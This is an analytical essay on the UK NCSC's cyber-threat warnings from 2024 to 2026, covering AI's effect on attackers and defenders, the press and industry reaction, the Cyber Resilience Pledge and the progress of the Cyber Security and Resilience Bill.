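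In the same lecture Horne questioned the word "risk", which had been central to his 2024 warning. Infosecurity Magazine reported him as saying that it encourages executives to aim for a level of danger they can tolerate, when they should think of a contest that never ends. He had already spoken of a "contest for cyberspace" in 2024, so this was more a change of emphasis than a new idea. "Contest" is a fair description of facing an opponent who adapts, but a hospital still needs an estimate of the risk to decide how much to spend on security and how much on nurses.

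### AI, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it

Horne did not mention AI in the 2024 speech, but the NCSC wrote in the Review that many states and criminals were already using it to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. It listed three uses from its January 2024 assessment: researching targets, tricking people into giving access, and analysing stolen data. It also expected AI to make attackers better at finding vulnerable devices, leaving people less time to install security updates before attacks began.

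The NCSC was more hopeful in its advance press release, where it said that AI would improve cyber defence more than it improved attackers' abilities. It did not say when this would happen or how large the effect would be. The claim is in tension with a passage in the Review, where the agency said that the "strategic advantage" defenders have historically enjoyed was diminishing.

Defenders could be losing ground even if AI helps them more than it helps attackers. The NCSC had other reasons for thinking they were. Companies now sell advanced hacking tools to buyers who could never have built them, and organisations keep moving more of their services and data online.

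The effect of AI also depends on how many defenders use it. Suppose AI adds ten points to the defences of any organisation that adopts it, and six points to the strength of every attacker. If only half of organisations adopt it, the average defence improves by five points, which is less than the attackers gain. Horne's main complaint in 2024 was that organisations weren't following the advice they already had, which is a reason to expect slow adoption.

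By November 2026, when Horne launched that year's Review, AI was his main theme. According to Martin, he expected a surge in incidents because AI could find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". ABC News reported that the NCSC, in the Review, also expected AI to scale up existing techniques more than to find new vulnerabilities.

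This is a stronger argument than the one Horne made in 2024, because it explains why the danger should rise even if attackers' aims stay the same. An old flaw is fairly safe while finding it takes a skilled person several days and there are thousands of more attractive targets. That protection disappears when searching takes little time or skill. Expected harm then rises because attackers make more attempts and a larger share of them succeed.

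There was some evidence for the first half of the argument: Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. On the second half, Martin noted that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Flaws that are found are not always exploited, and some of the people looking for them want to fix them.

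The NCSC also made forecasts that can be at least partly checked. In June 2026 it judged that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI against known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure by 2028. In November it gave the same probability that a ransomware attack on British infrastructure would use AI-powered malware by that year. The November forecast would be easy to fulfil, since a single attack would be enough, however little damage it did. "AI-powered" is also vague. It could mean malware that makes its own decisions during an attack or malware that someone wrote with an AI model's help, and the second is much easier to achieve.

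The NCSC was more confident than it had been two years earlier that defenders would come out ahead. It wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute described some practical ways to use this advantage in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduced a blog post written with the NCSC. Defenders can use AI to strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate intruders, and automate the response.

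A government trial supports this up to a point. Martin reported that Project DROMOS, a four-week pilot that officials extended to live government systems, used AI to find hundreds of potential security issues, including critical ones. An attacker with a similar tool could have found at least some of them, so finding them first helps the government, but only if it fixes them.

The NCSC accepted this, and warned that the advantage was "not a given" without investment. The difficulty is greatest for old systems whose makers no longer issue updates. Publishing a fix for a newer version can show attackers where to look in the older one, whose owner has nothing to install. This is probably true of many of the legacy systems that the National Audit Office counted in government.

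## How press, industry and government responded

### Stories written before the speech

Much of the press coverage describes the NCSC's advance press release, not the speech. *Cyber risk facing UK being ‘widely underestimated’, security chief warns* (Hughes, 2024), a Press Association story, appeared in The Independent at 12:01 am on 3 December. Horne spoke later that morning, so the story describes what he "will warn".

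Some journalists kept using the press release after Horne had spoken. Silicon UK put the release's wording into the past tense, and *UK Cyber Risks Are ‘Widely Underestimated,’ Warns Country’s Security Chief* (Jackson, 2024) still quoted its version of the "widening gap" two days later. The differences in wording hardly matter, but the release left out the break-ins at American telecoms companies, and Hughes, Jackson, Silicon UK and The Record didn't mention them either.

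Reporters chose different leads from the same material. Hughes used "widely underestimated" in the headline and opened with Russia and China. IT Pro's *UK underestimates threat from hostile states, says new NCSC head* mentions only states in its headline, although the article also covers criminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber-Attacks Surge as Threats Hit Harder, Warns NCSC* (2024) led with the growth in attacks and gave the tripling of the most severe incidents in the third paragraph. TRT World's *UK facing increased hostile activity in cyberspace, security official warns* (2024) led with the 16% rise in handled incidents. UKAuthority, which covers the public sector, led with the gap between threat and resilience.

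Reporters also had to decide who was underestimating the risk, because Horne hadn't specified. Hughes named public and private organisations, Infosecurity Magazine added the general public, and The Record referred to British society as a whole. These claims need different evidence, since a survey of company directors, for example, can't show what the public believes.

Some of the coverage got details wrong. Jackson wrote that the hostile activity came "largely" from Russia and China, a breakdown that neither Horne nor the Review had given. SC Media UK's *Ten Things We Learned from the NCSC's 2024 Annual Review* (2024) reported a threefold rise in both the 12 most severe incidents and all 89 nationally significant incidents, but the total of 89 was up by 44%.

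### Was the alarm new?

Alexander Martin, UK editor of The Record, wrote that Horne would "drive a shift in tone" from the NCSC's earlier warnings. He said there was some evidence that attacks had grown every year for five years, but the NCSC had neither confirmed the trend nor expressed alarm about it.

The claim about alarm is too strong. The NCSC (2023) launched the previous year's Review with a warning of an "enduring and significant" threat to critical infrastructure and an increase in aggressive cyber activity, and said the UK needed to accelerate its work to keep pace. The 2022 Review may have been calmer in tone, judging by a summary from NCC Group (2022), which sells security testing and consultancy. The summary describes ransomware as an "ever-present threat", which indicates its level rather than a trend.

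Martin was more accurate about the trend. The NCSC's 2023 launch statement described new kinds of attacker and more aggression, but it did not say that attacks in general had become more frequent. The NCSC's own figures offered little evidence of an increase, since it had counted 62 nationally significant incidents in each of the two previous years.

The account of the defences changed most. In 2023 Lindy Cameron, then chief executive of the NCSC, said the agency and its partners had supported efforts to improve the country's "collective resilience". A year later Horne said the defences were falling further behind. Both can be true if the defences were improving more slowly than the threat was growing. But a new chief executive may just be blunter about an unchanged situation, so the shift in tone is weak evidence that things got worse in 2024.

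### Agreement from people who sell security

The security industry agreed with Horne at once. In *News reaction* (2024), NCC Group's chief executive, Mike Maddison, said the Review revealed a "widening gap" between the country's risks and its ability to cope with them. His statement closely follows the summary at the top of the NCSC's press release, so it adds no independent evidence. NCC Group also does business connected to the NCSC's programmes and had recently become an approved provider under one of the agency's audit schemes.

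Jones (2024), in *NCSC cyber chief urges action on ‘widely underestimated’ cyber risks*, quoted two more suppliers, each of whom recommended something close to their own product. Andy Ward of Absolute Security, which sells software for protecting and restoring computers, advised companies to invest in recovery technology and in "real-time visibility across all devices". Matt Gibney of adCAPTCHA, which sells protection against bots, called bot networks a key part of the risk, although Horne had not mentioned bots.

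Ian Birdsey, a cyber specialist at the law firm Clyde & Co, told Jackson that global conflicts had made the UK more of a target and that cyberwarfare had become a routine part of war. His firm sells legal advice, so he had less of a product to promote, but he offered no data either.

The figures that circulated deserve some suspicion. Ward cited his company's finding that 47% of businesses had reported an increase in state-sponsored threats, but most businesses cannot tell who is attacking them. Jackson cited research that 99% of UK businesses had faced an attack in the past year, while the government's breaches survey put the figure at 43%.

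None of these full-length news reports quoted anyone who said that Horne was exaggerating or blaming victims, or that voluntary guidance had failed. This lack of objections is weaker support for his view than it seems, because security companies benefit from alarm and send comments to journalists on the day, while a shop owner who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to. When RUSI and the House of Lords did criticise the government, they said it was doing too little.

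Remedies left slightly more room for disagreement. Maddison wanted the "right market incentives" and responsibility "on the right shoulders", but didn't say who should bear it. The NCSC had been more specific in the Review, which UKAuthority reported as saying that public bodies, charities, schools and small firms often have to buy on price, and that this encourages suppliers to put speed to market ahead of security. Horne briefly mentioned this in the speech but spent more time on organisations that don't follow guidance.

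### The attacks of 2025 and the appeal to boards

In 2025, attackers hit the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, and the car maker Jaguar Land Rover, which suffered more than a month of disruption. According to The Record's *UK hit by record number of ‘nationally significant’ cyberattacks* (2025), the NCSC wrote its October 2025 Review with this kind of threat in mind and, under one subheading, told readers to "open your eyes" to the imminent risk to their economic security.

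The government also wrote to the chief executives and chairs of leading businesses, warning that hostile activity had become "more intense, frequent and sophisticated", much the same words Horne had used ten months earlier. Horne told business leaders that "hesitation is a vulnerability". Dan Jarvis, the security minister, arranged to meet representatives of FTSE 350 companies and ask them to make cyber resilience a board responsibility.

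The cases officials used support some parts of the warning better than others. They don't show that the companies had underestimated their risk, since a company can judge the odds correctly, spend sensibly and still suffer a serious attack. They aren't strong evidence of a trend either, because there are serious attacks in most years, and Horne already had those on Synnovis and the British Library as examples.

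Lucas Kello, who directs a cyber security research centre at the University of Oxford, called the Jaguar Land Rover attack "an economic security incident" and more than a company outage. He argued that the government's growth target is in danger if the top exporting sector stalls for weeks or months.

SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025), from a society for technology lawyers, cites government research that puts the average cost of a significant attack at over £190,000 and the total at about £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. These figures imply roughly 77,000 attacks a year, so "significant" here covers far more than the 204 incidents the NCSC graded as nationally significant. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, has estimated that a single attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily raise government borrowing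 by more than £30 billion, though this is a scenario rather than a forecast.

Jarnecki (2025), the RUSI researcher who had earlier questioned the value of Cyber Essentials, doubted after the 2025 Review whether the UK's strategy was working fast enough. He thought the NCSC was doing what it could within a "limited mandate", but he saw the attacks on the Co-op, JLR and Marks & Spencer as evidence that "business as usual is not enough". He inferred from the 50% rise in highly significant incidents that the threat was growing faster than defences were improving.

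Jarnecki's inference from the 50% rise is weaker than his doubt about the strategy. The rise was from 12 incidents to 18, and if the underlying rate were steady, a rise at least that large would still occur by chance about 18% of the time. But his point about the mandate doesn't depend on the count. The NCSC can publish advice and help victims, but somebody else has to make companies follow the advice if they ignore it.

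In July 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched another voluntary measure, the Cyber Resilience Pledge. Companies that sign it promise to treat cyber security as a matter for the board, use the NCSC's free Early Warning service and promote Cyber Essentials among their suppliers. *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* (Muncaster, 2026) lists Microsoft UK, Vodafone and Marks & Spencer among the signatories. According to SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026), the Co-op and JLR had not signed, and the pledge has no enforcement mechanism.

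Asking large companies to put pressure on their suppliers is sensible, because few businesses check their suppliers' security. But about 60 companies is a small start, and those that most need persuading probably won't volunteer.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The compulsory part of the government's response is the Bill that Horne endorsed in the speech. He wanted it to bring more services and supply chains under regulation, strengthen the regulators, and improve reporting to give the government a better picture of the risk.

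The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has progressed slowly. The government introduced it in November 2025, almost a year after the speech, and it had its second reading, the first full debate, on 6 January 2026. Comms Council UK then expected it to become law in the middle of the year (*Cyber Security and Resilience Bill undergoes second reading*, 2026). The government had to reintroduce it in a new parliamentary session on 14 May, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It reached the House of Lords in June.

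MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) lists the main groups that would face new duties: data centres, critical suppliers and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. In the Lords debate published in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the minister argued that managed service providers should be included because their deep access to customers' systems makes them an attractive way in.

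The Bill's rules on critical suppliers could cover a company like Synnovis. The Bill does not extend regulation to retailers or car makers, so it would protect a company like Marks & Spencer or JLR mainly by regulating the firms that run its IT. The government used the 2025 attacks to argue for urgency, but its main law is aimed at essential services.

The reporting rules could make Horne's claims easier to test. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), regulated organisations would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both the regulator and the NCSC would receive these. The rules also cover serious security breaches that have not yet disrupted a service, which would include some of the stealthy intrusions that spies prefer.

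If that works, the NCSC will depend less on victims choosing to come forward. The number of reports is also likely to jump when the law takes effect, regardless of any change in attacks, as it did when the NCSC changed how it collected reports in 2022/23. That will make the figures harder to compare for a while.

The Bill kept changing during 2026. In August, *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that ministers were considering a ban on buying from risky vendors. Peers debated making executives personally liable (SC Media UK, *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*). On 19 October, the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Secondary legislation would set out the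 details.

On 16 November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee said the government "appears complacent" and called for wider regulation, with enough money for regulators to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). By then, the Bill had been in development for more than five years.

The committee also said the public didn't fully know how often Russia, China and Iran were attacking the UK by means short of war. This partly supports Horne, since people who don't have the facts may well underestimate the danger. But the government is also partly responsible because it keeps much of the evidence secret, which better guidance won't change.

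MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. As of 5 December 2026, two years after the speech, it was not yet law.

### "Tech on the cheap"

By the time Horne launched the 2026 Review in November, he had broadened his criticism. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he said, according to Martin. He meant organisations that keep using systems their manufacturers no longer support, or put off upgrades to save money. He warned executives that they would end up explaining to investors and customers why food wasn't on the shelves or the lights weren't on.

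The government's budget had just included a plan to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches caused by insecure products. The plan took up an argument the NCSC had been making since at least the 2024 Review. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that the industry already knew how to build secure products but lacked the commercial incentives to do so.

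At present, a software company saves money by skipping a security check, and its customers pay most of the cost if criminals exploit the flaw. Making the company liable for some of the damage might make the check worth doing. But it is hard to prove that the product caused a breach when the customer may also have set it up badly or ignored an update.

In the 2026 Review, the NCSC wrote that even hackers linked to states often got in through flaws that the victim had not patched in time, though a fix was available. Making the supplier liable would do little about those cases, or about a hospital that keeps an unsupported system because it can't afford a new one. It would do more about flaws that should never have reached the customer.

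The government is also paying for some defences itself. Martin reports £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks. Unlike the pledge or the guidance, the centre could find weaknesses without first persuading thousands of boards to worry about them, but the owners of the affected systems would still have to fix them.
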